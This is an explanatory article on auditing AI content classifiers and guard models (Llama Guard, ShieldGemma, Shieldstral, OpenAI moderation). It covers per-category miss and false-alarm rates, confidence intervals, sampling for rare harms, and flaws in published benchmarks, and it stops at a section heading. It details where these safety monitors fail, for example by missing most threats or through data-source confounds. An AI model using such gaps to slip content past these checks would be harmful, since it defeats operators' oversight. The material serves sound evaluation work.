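# Uneven error rates across harm categories in single-score content classifiers

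## How one safety score covers many kinds of harm

A content classifier is a program that estimates whether a piece of text or an image breaks a written policy. Social platforms run classifiers on posts, and companies that offer chatbots run them on what users type and what the chatbot answers. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking guardrail models for safety, refusal, and latency* describes a common arrangement in which an input guard screens the prompt before the chatbot sees it and an output guard screens the answer. The second check is needed because an innocent-looking request can still produce a harmful answer. When the classifier is a language model trained to judge whether a prompt or a response is unsafe, it is called a guard model.

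The policy sorts disallowed content into harm categories. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) lists thirteen for the company's free moderation service, including harassment, graphic violence, and separate categories for stated intent to self-harm and instructions for self-harm. A category's guidelines, more than its name, determine what counts as a violation. *Llama Guard* (Inan, Upasani and colleagues, 2023), the paper that introduced Meta's guard model, sets a strict guideline for self-harm. When a person expresses an intent to self-harm, any reply without links to health resources is a violation, even if it is entirely supportive. Companies also divide the categories differently. *ShieldGemma* (2024), Google's counterpart to Llama Guard, puts instructions for suicide under "dangerous content", together with building firearms and explosives.

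The operator usually needs to decide only whether to allow or block each item, however many categories the policy has. A single-score classifier is a filter that bases this decision on one number per item, whatever kind of harm the item may contain. The operator picks a threshold, and the filter flags every item that scores at or above it.

### Where the one number comes from

In many guard models the number is the probability of a single word. Shieldstral, which Mistral's *Introducing Shieldstral* (2026) announced in August, receives the content along with a yes/no question about it. For every token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary, the model computes a raw value called a logit, and a higher logit makes that token a likelier next word. The code in the model card, Mistral's *Shieldstral 1.0 3B*, keeps only the values for "yes" and "no" and turns them into a score between 0 and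 1:

$$s = \frac{e^{z_{\text{yes}}}}{e^{z_{\text{yes}}} + e^{z_{\text{no}}}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(z_{\text{yes}} - z_{\text{no}})}}$$

The score depends only on the difference between the two logits. If they are equal, the score is 0.5, and if "yes" leads by 2, it is 0.88, so a score above the default threshold of 0.5 means that "yes" is the more likely of the two words. For an overall decision across several policies, Mistral advises operators to list the categories in the instructions and ask one broad question, "Is this content unsafe?". A single score then covers threats, sexual content and weapons together. The same model can also answer one narrow question per policy, giving a separate score for each. An auditor therefore needs to know both which model the operator installed and which question the operator asked.

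Llama Guard works in much the same way, except that its first word is "safe" or "unsafe" and a list of violated categories follows on the next line. Inan and colleagues read the score from the probability of the first token. The model writes the list after that token, so the list has no influence on the score, even though it looks like an explanation of the verdict.

Other classifiers compute a score for every category, and the operator or the evaluator keeps the largest:

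$$\hat{y} = \max(\hat{y}_{1}, \hat{y}_{2}, \ldots, \hat{y}_{n})$$

Some systems score each harm category separately and use the highest score as the overall score. Google's team did this with ShieldGemma, asking the model about one harm type at a time. Mozilla.ai does it in a software wrapper for OpenAI's service, documented under the title *OpenAI Moderation*. The wrapper takes the highest of thirteen category scores and applies one threshold, 0.5 by default, in addition to OpenAI's own flags. If a text scores 0.41 for self-harm, 0.07 for violence and less for everything else, its overall score is 0.41, and the wrapper lets it pass unless OpenAI has flagged it. A single threshold makes sense only if a score of 0.41 means about the same for self-harm as for violence. Each added category also gives a harmless text another chance to cross the threshold, so false alarms accumulate. The maximum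 does not show whether the right category was flagged. Inan and colleagues, who used it to compare moderation services, counted an item as flagged if any category was positive, so a threat that triggered only the profanity score would still count as correctly detected.

Some interfaces return no usable score. According to Mozilla.ai's page on its wrapper for Meta's model, also called *Llama Guard*, the output is a verdict and the codes of the violated categories, with the score left empty. The verdict amounts to a 0 or 1, with a threshold already fixed by whoever built the system. Google's *ShieldGemma* objects to such designs because a bare yes or no limits an operator's ability to set custom thresholds. OpenAI's service returns both a verdict and scores. According to *Moderations*, its reference page for developers, a top-level field called "flagged" is true whenever any category is flagged,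 and the response also includes thirteen scores. A developer who reads only "flagged" gets the verdict without the scores.

### Counting the errors

A filter can miss harmful content or raise a false alarm on harmless content, and *Safety-Flag* (2026) gives an example of each. In the first, a model passed the statement that disabled children should not be allowed in public schools, which is exclusionary but contains no slur. In the second, a model flagged a harmless remark that a person had made about themselves.

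Suppose an auditor runs a filter over 10,000 items whose correct labels are known:

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 927 | 73 | 1,000 |
| Harmless | 180 | 8,820 | 9,000 |

The four counts are 927 true positives (TP), 73 false negatives (FN), 180 false positives (FP) and 8,820 true negatives (TN). The usual measures are all calculated from them.

| Measure | Meaning | Formula | Value here |
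|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate | Share of all items that are harmful | (TP + FN) / all | 10.0% |
| Recall | Share of harmful items that the filter flags | TP / (TP + FN) | 92.7% |
| Miss rate | Share of harmful items that it passes | FN / (TP + FN) | 7.3% |
| False-alarm rate | Share of harmless items that it flags | FP / (FP + TN) | 2.0% |
| Precision | Share of flagged items that are harmful | TP / (TP + FP) | 83.7% |
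| F1 | Harmonic mean of precision and recall | 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN) | 88.0% |
| Accuracy | Share of all items judged correctly | (TP + TN) / all | 97.5% |

Accuracy is the least informative of these for a safety filter. A program that flagged nothing would reach 90% on the same items, and *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026) warns that many correct negatives can keep accuracy high despite substantial missed risk. F1 avoids this problem because, as *RePolicy* (2026) points out, it does not count true negatives. F1 is a common headline figure. For example, *Shieldstral* (2026), the technical report on Mistral's model, leads with an average F1 of 84.9% on text. But F1 weights misses and false alarms equally, which few operators would do.

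Recall and the false-alarm rate each use one row of the first table. Precision uses both rows, so it changes with the base rate even if recall and the false-alarm rate stay the same. Base rates vary widely. In *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026), human annotators judged 2.7% of randomly chosen posts on the social network Bluesky to be unsafe, compared with 83.7% of posts that Bluesky's own system had moderated. If the filter above kept its recall of 92.7% and its false-alarm rate of 2% on both sets, its precision would be about 56% on the random posts and 99.6% on the moderated ones.

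All the measures in the table except the base rate also depend on the threshold. AUC, the area under the curve of recall against the false-alarm rate, does not. It is the chance that a random harmful item scores higher than a random harmless one, with 0.5 for guessing, and computing it properly requires the scores themselves. If only the verdicts are used and ties count as half, the result is the average of recall and the share of harmless items passed, which for the filter above is (0.927 + 0.980) / 2, or about 0.95. *Benchmarking Open-Source Safety Guard Models* (Harsh, Sarmah and Pasquali, 2026) lists a "ROC-AUC" of 0.730 for the guard model Nemotron Safety, and the same value follows from the model's recall and precision at a single setting. Such a figure describes one threshold and is not evidence of how well the model separates harmful from harmless items at other thresholds.

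### What a pooled figure hides

So far, the example has treated its 1,000 harmful items as one group. Suppose 900 of them are depictions of violence and 100 are threats, and the filter catches 98% of the violence and 45% of the threats. It then catches 882 plus 45, or 927 items, for a pooled recall of 92.7%. The table of counts does not show that the filter misses more than half of the threats.

Pooled recall is an average of the recalls for the separate categories, weighted by how many items of each the test set happens to hold:

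$$R_{\text{pooled}} = \sum_{c} w_c R_c, \qquad w_c = \frac{n_c}{\sum_{k} n_k}$$

Here $n_c$ is the number of harmful items in category $c$ and $R_c$ is the recall on them. The weights come from the test set, so changing its mix of categories changes the pooled recall even if the classifier stays the same. The filter has a pooled recall of 71.5% on 500 depictions of violence and 500 threats, but 50.3% on 100 depictions of violence and 900 threats.

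The mix can also decide which of two filters looks better. A second filter that catches 90% of both kinds scores 90.0% on the original test set, below the first filter's 92.7%, but it scores higher than the first when violence makes up less than about 85% of the harmful items. Both rankings are correct for the traffic they describe, and an operator whose users send many threats would want the second filter.

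Real data sets can be at least as lopsided as this one. The 6,769 harmful prompts that Inan and colleagues collected for training and testing Llama Guard include 3,915 on criminal planning and 89 on suicide and self-harm. On that mix, a classifier that missed every self-harm prompt would lose 1.3 percentage points of pooled recall. The average can conceal real gaps between categories. Across the 24 systems in *BELLS-O* (2026), mean detection was 77.6% for self-harm inputs and 90.1% for physical harm.

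One remedy is to give every category the same weight. *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* (2026) reports F1 both as a "micro" figure from pooled counts and as a "macro" figure that averages fifteen categories equally. In the example, macro-averaged recall would be 71.5%, which is low enough to suggest a problem, but a filter with 71.5% recall on both categories would get the same score. Averaging over benchmarks helps less, because it does not change the mix of categories within each data set. Artificial Analysis, for example, weights its three data sets equally only so that the largest, with 5,083 of the 7,232 prompts, does not dominate.

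The weighted-average rule also requires each harmful item to be counted only once. Many items fit more than one category, such as a threat containing a racial slur. In Harsh and colleagues' benchmark, the category counts add up to 78,380, but the benchmark has only 43,393 harmful items. Unless the table is in error, many items must be counted more than once, and the category recalls and counts alone are not enough to calculate the pooled recall.

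### Harmless items have no category

Misses can be split by category because every harmful item breaks a particular rule. A harmless item, such as a cake recipe, breaks no rule, so false alarms can't be split the same way. The 9,000 harmless items in the example have a single false-alarm rate of 2%, which can't be divided between violence and threats using their labels.

Inan and colleagues describe a "1-vs-all" test for classifiers with separate category scores. It counts everything outside the category of interest as negative, including items that are harmful in some other way. A bomb recipe should score low for self-harm, so a high self-harm score is an error. The test doesn't work for a classifier with a single "unsafe" score, because that classifier is supposed to flag the bomb recipe. It can still be tested with their "1-vs-benign" comparison, which sets the harmful items of one category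 against harmless items only. They caution that this comparison can give optimistic results because it may remove the hardest negatives.

So a false-alarm rate "for self-harm" is defined only for a particular set of harmless items, chosen because they resemble self-harm content. These benign look-alikes, such as suicide-prevention leaflets, share a category's subject or vocabulary without breaking its rule. Chatbots also produce look-alikes. OpenAI tells developers that a refusal can still trigger a flag if it discusses harmful content.

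The measured false-alarm rate can change severalfold with the choice of test set. In the test results that Mozilla.ai publishes with its *Llama Guard* wrapper, the rate is 2.8% on XSTest, whose 250 safe prompts contain words often associated with unsafe requests, and 12.6% on OR-Bench, another benchmark for false alarms. Each figure applies only to the prompts tested, so neither is Llama Guard's false-alarm rate in general or for any one category.

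An auditor needs both harmful and harmless items for each category, but many benchmarks supply only the harmful ones. In the set that Harsh and colleagues used, all 35,938 harmless items come from one source, a collection of naturally occurring prompts with toxicity scores. All the self-harm items come from another source, which contributed no harmless ones. A filter that flagged every mention of suicide could have near-perfect recall on self-harm in such a test, and its false positives would show up only where the toxicity prompts happened to mention suicide.

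## Measuring misses and false alarms for each category

An audit by category starts with a written policy. For each category, the auditor then collects harmful items and benign look-alikes, has people label every item, runs the filter, and reports a miss rate and a false-alarm rate, each with an uncertainty interval. The steps follow this order because an auditor who has already seen the scores can easily, without meaning to, bias the result by redrawing a definition or dropping an awkward item.

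### Fixing the policy and collecting the items

Companies divide harms into categories differently, and some of one company's categories have no counterpart in another's. Perspective API, a comment-scoring service from Google's Jigsaw unit, had no self-harm category when Inan and colleagues tested it. An auditor therefore has to choose whether to measure errors against the policy the developer trained the filter on or the policy the operator wants to enforce. The operator usually cares about the second, but some of the misses measured that way will be differences between the two policies, not failures of detection.

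Each category needs a definition, examples from both sides of the line, and a rule for borderline items. The rule for borderline items can greatly change the number of misses and false alarms. *SEA-SafeguardBench* (Tasawong, Ngui and colleagues, 2025), a safety benchmark for Southeast Asian languages, labels items "sensitive" when annotators reached no clear majority. It counts sensitive prompts as safe and sensitive responses as harmful. Both choices are defensible, but a filter that flags every sensitive item gets false alarms on the prompts and correct detections on the responses. The benchmark also includes results without the sensitive items, so readers can see how much the rule matters.

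Harmful items can come from logged traffic, existing data sets, or people who write them for the audit. The look-alikes should come from the same sources. For threats, they might include song lyrics, jokes between friends, and a message from someone asking for help because a former partner has threatened them. Asking the same writer for both can produce close matches. Tasawong and colleagues had native speakers choose topics from their own culture and then write a safe and an unsafe prompt on each.

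Harmless look-alikes are harder to classify than ordinary traffic, so a false-alarm rate measured on them will overstate how often the filter wrongly flags a typical user's content. An auditor should also test the filter on a random sample of ordinary harmless items and report that false-alarm rate separately. If the two sets are combined, the rate depends mostly on how much of each is included.

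### Which items count as negatives

The filter in the earlier example, which catches 45 of 100 threats, shows how heavily the 1-vs-all test penalises a single-score classifier. Its figures for threats are:

| Negatives | Number | Flagged | False-alarm rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything except threats | 9,900 | 1,062 | 10.7% | 4.1% |
| Harmless items only | 9,000 | 180 | 2.0% | 20.0% |

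Of the 1,062 "false alarms" in the first row, 882 are depictions of violence, which the filter is supposed to flag. If the developer improved the filter to catch all 900 depictions in the test set, its false-alarm rate for threats would rise to 10.9%.

AUC has the same problem. Inan and colleagues' data set has 89 self-harm prompts, 6,680 other harmful prompts and 7,228 safe ones. Suppose a filter ranked every harmful prompt above every safe one, without favouring any kind of harm. Its AUC for self-harm would be 1.0 against the safe prompts but about 0.76 against all the other prompts, because a filter that isn't meant to distinguish kinds of harm would rank a self-harm prompt above another harmful one only half the time.

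Testing each category against everything else is still fair for a guard model that is asked about one category at a time. Inan and colleagues tested Llama Guard this way, with only the category of interest in its instructions. They tested the competing services against harmless items only, so the two sets of category results come from different tests, and Llama Guard's was harder.

Inan and colleagues warn that comparing a category's harmful examples only with harmless ones can make results look too good, and this warning still applies. For a single-score classifier, the solution is to add harmless examples that resemble harmful ones, since these are the hard cases that the filter should pass.

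### Labelling and scoring

People should label the items under the written policy without seeing the filter's scores. This is expensive, so many teams use another classifier for part of the labelling. For *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails*, three language models labelled 32,460 items. The team accepted the labels for the 20,133 items on which all three models agreed and sent the other 12,327 items to human annotators. The method's weakness is that nobody checks errors that all three models share.

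Measured recall is too high when the filter under audit tends to miss the same threats as the model that labelled the test set. Suppose the labelling model recognises 70 of 100 real threats, and the filter catches 65 of those 70 but only 5 of the other 30. Measured recall is 93%, while true recall is 70%. The other 30 threats are labelled harmless in the test set, so the 5 that the filter caught count as false alarms.

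Even a classifier that only picks which items people will label can distort the result. *TWGuard* (Chu, Wang and Huang, 2026), which describes a guard model for Taiwanese usage, took its harmless items from texts that an automatic screen had scored low for toxicity. Harmless texts that resemble harmful ones tend to score high in such a screen, so few of them would have passed. The guard model's false-alarm rate of 0.2% on the resulting test set is therefore probably lower than users would see. A simple check is to have people label random samples of both the texts that passed the screen and those that didn't.

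Testers have to choose the threshold before the final run. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026), a guide to test design, says that the final test data must never be used to select a threshold, because the threshold that scores best on one test set owes its score partly to luck. Inan and colleagues broke this rule in favour of a competitor, Microsoft. Microsoft's service returns severity levels instead of probabilities, and they tried each level as a cut-off and kept the one with the highest average precision on the data set.

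### How many items each category needs

A filter that catches 45 of 50 self-harm items has a measured recall of 90%, but another 50 items would probably give a different figure. The Wilson interval gives a range of plausible values for the true rate. With $\hat{p}$ as the measured rate, $n$ as the number of items behind it and $z = 1.96$ for 95% confidence, it is

$$\frac{\hat{p} + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}$$

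If a filter catches 45 of 50 self-harm items in a test set, the 95% confidence interval for its catch rate runs from about 79% to 96%. The filter may therefore miss as few as one self-harm item in 25 or as many as one in five. If it catches 450 of 500, the interval narrows to between about 87% and 92%.

The textbook alternative, $\hat{p} \pm z\sqrt{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})/n}$, fails in the cases where safety audits need it. If a filter catches 50 of 50 harmful items, the formula gives an interval of zero width at 100%, whereas the Wilson interval starts at 93%. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, simulated many small test sets and found that the textbook formula's 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time even with 100 items. They also argue that each sub-task of a large benchmark needs its own interval, because a large total does not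 make the estimate for any one part precise. Each harm category needs its own interval for the same reason.

For recall, $n$ is the number of harmful items in the category, however large the rest of the test set is. Anglin (2026), in *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models*, worked out how many are needed for a 95% interval of a chosen width, using a close relative of the Wilson interval:

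| Expected recall | Within 10 points | Within 5 points | Within 2.5 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 78 | 320 | 1,288 |
| 80% | 61 | 245 | 983 |
| 90% | 40 | 145 | 562 |
| 95% | 31 | 93 | 314 |

The categories where a classifier is weakest need the most test items, but auditors often have the fewest items for them. Auditing a policy with thirteen categories and an expected recall of 80% in each would take 3,185 harmful items in total to get intervals of plus or minus five points for each category.

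False-alarm rates need large samples too, because the rates are small and operators care about small differences. Two false alarms among 100 look-alikes give an interval from 0.6% to 7.0%, while 20 among 1,000 give an interval from 1.3% to 3.1%.

Differences between categories are harder to establish than the rates themselves. If the filter catches 45 of 50 self-harm items and 40 of 50 threats, the 95% interval for the ten-point gap runs from about −4 to +24 points, so the two categories might not differ. An audit with more categories is also more likely to include one that looks bad by chance. With thirteen independent 95% intervals, the chance that at least one misses the true value is nearly 50%.

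All of this assumes that the items are independent, but many test sets contain several rewordings of one prompt. If a filter misses the original, it will probably miss the rewordings. The usual correction divides $n$ by $1 + (m-1)\rho$, where $m$ is the number of versions of each prompt and $\rho$ is the correlation between results on versions of the same prompt. For 150 threats consisting of 50 prompts in three versions each, with a correlation of 0.5, the effective sample size is 75. Anglin recommends using the effective sample size in the Wilson formula, with a further small correction when there are few original prompts.

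A report on the example filter could then look like the table below, if the auditor had also run 200 look-alikes for each category:

| | Harmful items | Miss rate (95% interval) | Harmless items | False-alarm rate (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violence | 900 | 2.0% (1.3–3.1%) | 200 look-alikes | 6.0% (3.5–10.2%) |
| Threats | 100 | 55.0% (45.2–64.4%) | 200 look-alikes | 15.0% (10.7–20.6%) |
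| Ordinary traffic | – | – | 9,000 | 2.0% (1.7–2.3%) |

### Harms too rare for a random sample

A collected test set measures recall on the harmful items that the auditor found or wrote. Users may phrase things differently, so an operator will also want to know recall on real traffic. If one item in 10,000 is a threat, someone has to label about a million randomly sampled items to find 100 threats.

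In *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act*, Wei, Zufall and Jia (2023) examine how platforms could report recall under European Union law. To measure recall, an auditor has to estimate how many harmful items the filter missed by sampling unflagged traffic. By their formula, estimating a harmful share of 1 in 1,000 to within 20% of its value takes a random sample of about 96,000 items, and a share of 1 in 10,000 takes about 960,000.

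One proposed method is stratified sampling. The auditor sorts the traffic into bands by a classifier's score, labels a random sample from each band, and scales the results up to the full band. If band $h$ holds $N_h$ items and the auditor labels $n_h$ of them, each labelled item represents $N_h/n_h$ items. Estimated recall is the scaled-up number of harmful items in the flagged bands divided by the scaled-up number in all bands.

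Suppose an auditor labels 4,000 out of a million items, looking for threats:

| Score band | Items | Labelled | Threats found | Each stands for | Estimated threats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and above (flagged) | 2,000 | 500 | 15 | 4 | 60 |
| 0.1 to 0.5 | 18,000 | 1,500 | 3 | 12 | 36 |
| Below 0.1 | 980,000 | 2,000 | 0 | 490 | 0 |

Weighted recall is 60 out of 96, or 63%. The unweighted figure of 15 out of 18, or 83%, is too high because the auditor sampled the flagged band much more heavily than the others.

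The bottom row is more worrying for the auditor. If one of those 2,000 items had been a threat, it would have represented 490 threats, and estimated recall would have dropped to 10%. Finding none in 2,000 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.15%, or 1,470 missed threats. *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals* (2012) describes how estimates of this kind tend to overstate recall in document search, where the same problem arises. When the sample of unflagged items contains nothing relevant, estimated recall is exactly 100%.

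Stratification saves labour. *An AI-powered Tool for Central Bank Business Liaisons* (2025) simulated a rare topic in business interviews and drew 60 paragraphs from each of ten score bands. This reduced the spread of the recall estimate to 0.014, from 0.034 under random sampling. Wei and colleagues saved up to half of the labelling on comments from news sites, and between 15% and 42% in six Reddit communities. Even a saving of half would leave 480,000 of the 960,000 labels. Wei and colleagues recommend bands with equal numbers of items and a small pilot sample in each, then more labelling in the bands where the pilot results vary most.

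A filter gives low scores to the threats it misses, so sorting by its scores may leave them among the harmless items. A separate classifier built for threats may put them in a smaller, higher-scoring band. A bad sorting classifier makes the estimate less precise but does not bias it, as long as people supply the labels. For the rarest harms, though, an auditor will usually have to measure the miss rate on collected items and use traffic only for precision and false alarms.

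### Comparing categories with different base rates

Precision is tempting to report by category, because it describes what human reviewers will see in their queue. It can't be compared across categories unless their base rates match. Williams (2020), in *The Effect of Class Imbalance on Precision-Recall Curves*, sets out the dependence. With recall $R$, false-alarm rate $F$ and base rate $\pi$,

$$\text{precision} = \frac{R\,\pi}{R\,\pi + F\,(1-\pi)}$$

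For a filter with 80% recall and a 2% false-alarm rate, this gives:

| Base rate | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 98% | 88% |
| 10% | 82% | 81% |
| 1% | 29% | 42% |
| 0.01% | 0.4% | 0.8% |

The filter is equally good at telling harmful from harmless items in every row. If violence made up 10% of one test set and threats 1% of another, a reader comparing 82% with 29% would wrongly conclude that the filter was worse at threats.

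A classifier's precision depends on how common harmful items are in the test set. Chu and colleagues measured a precision of 84% for Llama Guard 3 on a set with 20% harmful items. Only 7.18% of the items in the larger pool they drew the set from were harmful. At that base rate, the same recall and false-alarm rate would give a precision of about 63%.

AUPRC, the area under the curve of precision against recall, has the same problem, since a lower base rate lowers the whole curve. An uninformative score has an AUPRC equal to the base rate, so the chance level differs by category. In Inan and colleagues' results, OpenAI's moderation service had an AUPRC of 0.596 on criminal planning and 0.417 on self-harm. With only harmless prompts as negatives, the chance level is about 0.35 for criminal planning and 0.012 for self-harm. The self-harm AUPRC is lower but much further above chance, so comparing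 the two values can't show which category the service detects better.

*A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC under Class Imbalance* (2024) argues that this dependence makes AUPRC a poor tool for comparing models in general. To compare categories, an auditor can use recall and the false-alarm rate, or AUC, none of which changes with the base rate. If reviewers need precision, they can use the formula above to calculate it for every category at one common base rate, or at each category's real base rate to plan the work.

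### When category and source cannot be told apart

Suppose an auditor takes threats from a forum full of short, misspelled posts and weapons questions from a set of tidy prompts written by a language model. The filter catches 60% of the threats and 95% of the weapons questions. It might be weak on threats or on forum posts, and the auditor can't tell which by collecting more data from the same two sources. In the benchmark that Harsh and colleagues used, even the self-harm items and the harmless items come from different sources.

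A classifier's measured performance can depend heavily on the source of the test items. *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails* trained several guard models on seven data sets and held out two others. One model's F1 for unsafe items was 91% on test items from the seven training sources and 46% on items from the two held-out sources. Part of the drop may come from different base rates, which also affect F1. Similarly, an audit of a commercial filter may overstate its performance if the developer trained the filter on the public data sets that the audit uses.

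The remedy is to draw each category from at least two sources, take both harmful and harmless items from each source, and compare categories within a source. Adding generated items may only replace one dominant source with another. Chu and colleagues' annotators found 669 harmful items in real text, 621 of them from a single Taiwanese forum. To reduce the forum's share, the researchers had a language model turn harmless chatbot prompts into harmful ones. After human checking, these added 633 items, nearly half of the harmful total.

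Recall for a category can also mislead when items have several labels. In *Triaging Threats to Specialized Guardrails*, 35% of the unsafe items break more than one rule. Suppose 35 of 100 threats also contain a slur, and a filter catches 34 of those but only 30 of the other 65. Its recall is 64% on all threats but 46% on threats without a slur, so it may be reacting to the slurs. Reporting recall on single-label items next to the overall figure shows this difference.

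F1 can't be used to detect a filter that flags everything if the test set contains only harmful items. Precision on such a set is always 100%, so a filter that flags everything gets an F1 of 100%, and one that catches only half the items still gets 67%. HiveTrace, which runs a leaderboard of guard models, reports only the miss rate and recall for these sets, and only false alarms for sets of safe items.

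### A checklist for someone else's audit

- Find the written policy, the threshold and the exact question or settings used in the test. If production differs in any of these, the results may not carry over.
- Look up the number of harmful and harmless items in every category. HiveTrace, for one, publishes neither sample sizes nor intervals, and warns that small differences in rank may mean nothing.
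- Compute a Wilson interval for the worst category and for the most dangerous one, after grouping rewordings of the same prompt.
- Check what the auditor used as negatives. For a single-score classifier, other kinds of harm should not be among them.
- Read some of the look-alikes. If they are cake recipes, the false-alarm rate applies only to easy cases.
- Ask who labelled the items, whether they saw the filter's scores, and whether another classifier chose what they labelled.
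- List the sources of each category. If a category has only one, treat its result as a result about that source.
- Find out how the auditor counted items with several labels.
- Next to each precision, F1 or AUPRC figure, write the base rate of the test set. If the report gives no base rate, do not compare the figures across categories.
- For recall estimated from traffic, check the weights and how many harmful items turned up in the lowest score band. If there were none, ask for the upper limit.
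- Check the definition of "false negative rate". Wei and colleagues use it for the share of unflagged items that are harmful. For one keyword filter that share was 4.1%, although the filter missed about two thirds of the toxic comments.

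## What published audits have found

Several published audits report gaps of 30 points or more between a filter's best and worst harm categories. Most of these audits would fail some of the checks above, so part of each gap may come from how the auditors chose, labelled or counted items.

### Naming the category and blocking the item

OpenAI gives developers an AUPRC for each of the thirteen categories in its moderation service. The table groups them by subject:

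| Broad category | AUPRC | Narrower category | AUPRC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 0.950 | Sexual content involving minors | 0.872 |
| Violence | 0.875 | Graphic violence | 0.822 |
| Self-harm | 0.841 | Stated intent to self-harm | 0.826 |
| | | Instructions for self-harm | 0.673 |
| Harassment | 0.832 | Threatening harassment | 0.637 |
| Hate | 0.790 | Threatening hate | 0.711 |
| Illicit acts | 0.747 | Illicit acts involving violence or weapons | 0.725 |

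The document dates from June 2026, but OpenAI ran the tests in September 2024, when it released the model. OpenAI doesn't state the base rate of any category, which makes AUPRC hard to interpret.

All seven narrower categories score below the broad category they belong to, but base rates alone could produce this pattern. OpenAI defines threatening harassment as harassment that also includes violence or serious harm, so it can't be more common than harassment if the labels are consistent. A lower base rate lowers the AUPRC. The narrower category also has negatives that are harder to classify, because they include insults without threats. The table is therefore weak evidence that the service detects threats less well than insults.

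The table also does not show how much harmful content gets through, because the service may flag a threat for violence even if the threat scores low for threatening harassment.

In *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPU-Deployable Safety Classification*, Cruz Filho, Neves and colleagues (2026) tested Llama Guard 3 8B, an earlier version of Meta's guard model, on 1,176 harmful prompts in seven categories. Its F1 was 0.775 for physical harm and 0.384 for illicit acts such as fraud and drug offences. These scores measure whether the model assigned the right category. Labelling a fraud prompt as harmful advice lowers the F1 for both categories, even though a filter would have blocked the prompt.

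Cruz Filho and colleagues report only pooled figures for the block decision. The model blocked 73.6% of 5,761 harmful prompts and 4.8% of 600 harmless ones. Their breakdown of the errors suggests that in the weak categories the model misses some harmful prompts entirely, as well as assigning some to the wrong harm category. When it got a category wrong, it most often called the prompt safe, especially for hate and defamation, followed by illicit acts. The labels are a source of uncertainty because the team converted them from other benchmarks' categories without checking the result against human judgement.

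### Fourteen guard models on one benchmark

Harsh and colleagues measured the block decision by category. They ran 14 open guard models on 79,331 items and recorded whether each model classified each item as safe or unsafe. The table gives the average recall and the results for three models: Alibaba's Qwen Guard, Meta's Llama Guard 4, and EthicalEye, a small toxicity classifier.

| | Average of 14 | Qwen Guard | Llama Guard 4 | EthicalEye |
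|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-harm | 78% | 97.7% | 81.5% | 41.6% |
| Violence | 71% | 98.0% | 80.7% | 18.6% |
| Hate speech | 62% | 89.2% | 32.8% | 48.3% |
| Sexual content | 59% | 89.1% | 29.7% | 77.5% |
| Health misinformation | 57% | 82.2% | 57.4% | 21.5% |
| Harassment | 54% | 77.8% | 18.6% | 89.5% |
| Profanity | 51% | 76.3% | 12.1% | 92.3% |
| Threats | 43% | 72.6% | 20.5% | 44.2% |
| *Harmless items flagged* | | *46%* | *11%* | *36%* |

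The last row gives each model's false-alarm rate, calculated from its overall recall and precision, which matters for interpreting the other rows. EthicalEye flags harmless items about twice as often as violent ones. Qwen Guard has the highest overall recall of the 14 models but flags nearly half of the harmless items. It can answer "safe", "unsafe" or "controversial", and both rates are high largely because the researchers counted "controversial" as unsafe. Counting it as safe would cut the model's overall recall from 84% to 47%, and its false-alarm rate from 46% to about 7%.

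The averages also depend on which models are in the group. One of the 14 is a politeness classifier and another detects only hate speech, so neither should be expected to catch self-harm. Without these two and EthicalEye, average recall rises to 90% for self-harm but only to 46% for threats.

Harsh and colleagues report that Llama Guard missed 18.9% of explicit harms and 83.0% of implicit ones, and they suggest that it relies on keywords. They do not define the two groups, but 18.9% is the average miss rate for violence and self-harm, and 83.0% is within 0.1 percentage points of the average for harassment, profanity and threats. If those are the groups, reliance on keywords doesn't explain the results, because a keyword filter catches swear words most easily and Llama Guard missed 88% of the profanity. A simpler explanation is that Llama Guard 4 follows a public list of hazards that has no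 category for profanity.

#### Are the gaps between categories or between data sets?

The benchmark combines four data sets, and the categories are spread unevenly across them. RealToxicityPrompts supplies all the harmless items and 31,583 of the 43,393 harmful ones, including most of the threats and profanity. The 173 self-harm items come from BeaverTails, which human annotators labelled.

The models' results differ sharply between BeaverTails and RealToxicityPrompts. Llama Guard caught 63% of the harmful items from BeaverTails and 22% of those from RealToxicityPrompts, while EthicalEye caught 31% and 71%. Of the 14 models, EthicalEye has the third-highest recall on RealToxicityPrompts and the second-lowest on BeaverTails, although Harsh and colleagues say that the ranking of models is consistent across sources. A model's low recall on threats could therefore be due to low recall on text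 from RealToxicityPrompts rather than to the harm category.

The labels for that source are also doubtful. Harsh and colleagues called a text harmful if Perspective API, the comment-scoring service, gave it more than 0.5 on any of seven dimensions. Their counts at other cutoffs show that 37,513 of the 67,521 texts, or 56%, have a top score between 0.4 and 0.6. A text at 0.49 counts as harmless and one at 0.51 as harmful, so many of the apparent errors must be disagreements about borderline cases. Each score also averages the opening of a text and its continuation, but the study evaluated only prompts. If the models were given only the opening, some labels depend on words they never received.

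The study's "threshold sensitivity analysis" varies this labelling cutoff and keeps the models' own thresholds fixed. As the cutoff rises from 0.3 to 0.7, Qwen Guard's recall rises from 71% to 92% and its precision drops from 96.5% to 34%. These shifts occur because the number of items that count as harmful falls from 71,852 to 19,372, while the model flags about 53,000 items at every cutoff. The analysis therefore doesn't show how lowering the filter's threshold would affect its handling of threats.

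Even the number of threats is uncertain, because many of the 17,187 items listed under threats may be harmless. The category counts add up to more than the number of harmful items. Their sum is close to the size of the whole benchmark, so they probably include harmless items, and double counting may not be the reason for the excess.

Comparing two categories from the same source avoids some of these problems, but large gaps remain. Threats and profanity both come mainly from RealToxicityPrompts, with labels from the same service. DuoGuard, another of the 14 models, caught 77% of the profanity and 24% of the threats, and EthicalEye caught 92% and 44%. Seven of the 14 models did better on profanity, and the other seven did better on threats. MD-Judge, for example, caught 43% of the profanity and 68% of the threats.

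### Harmful and harmless items in pairs

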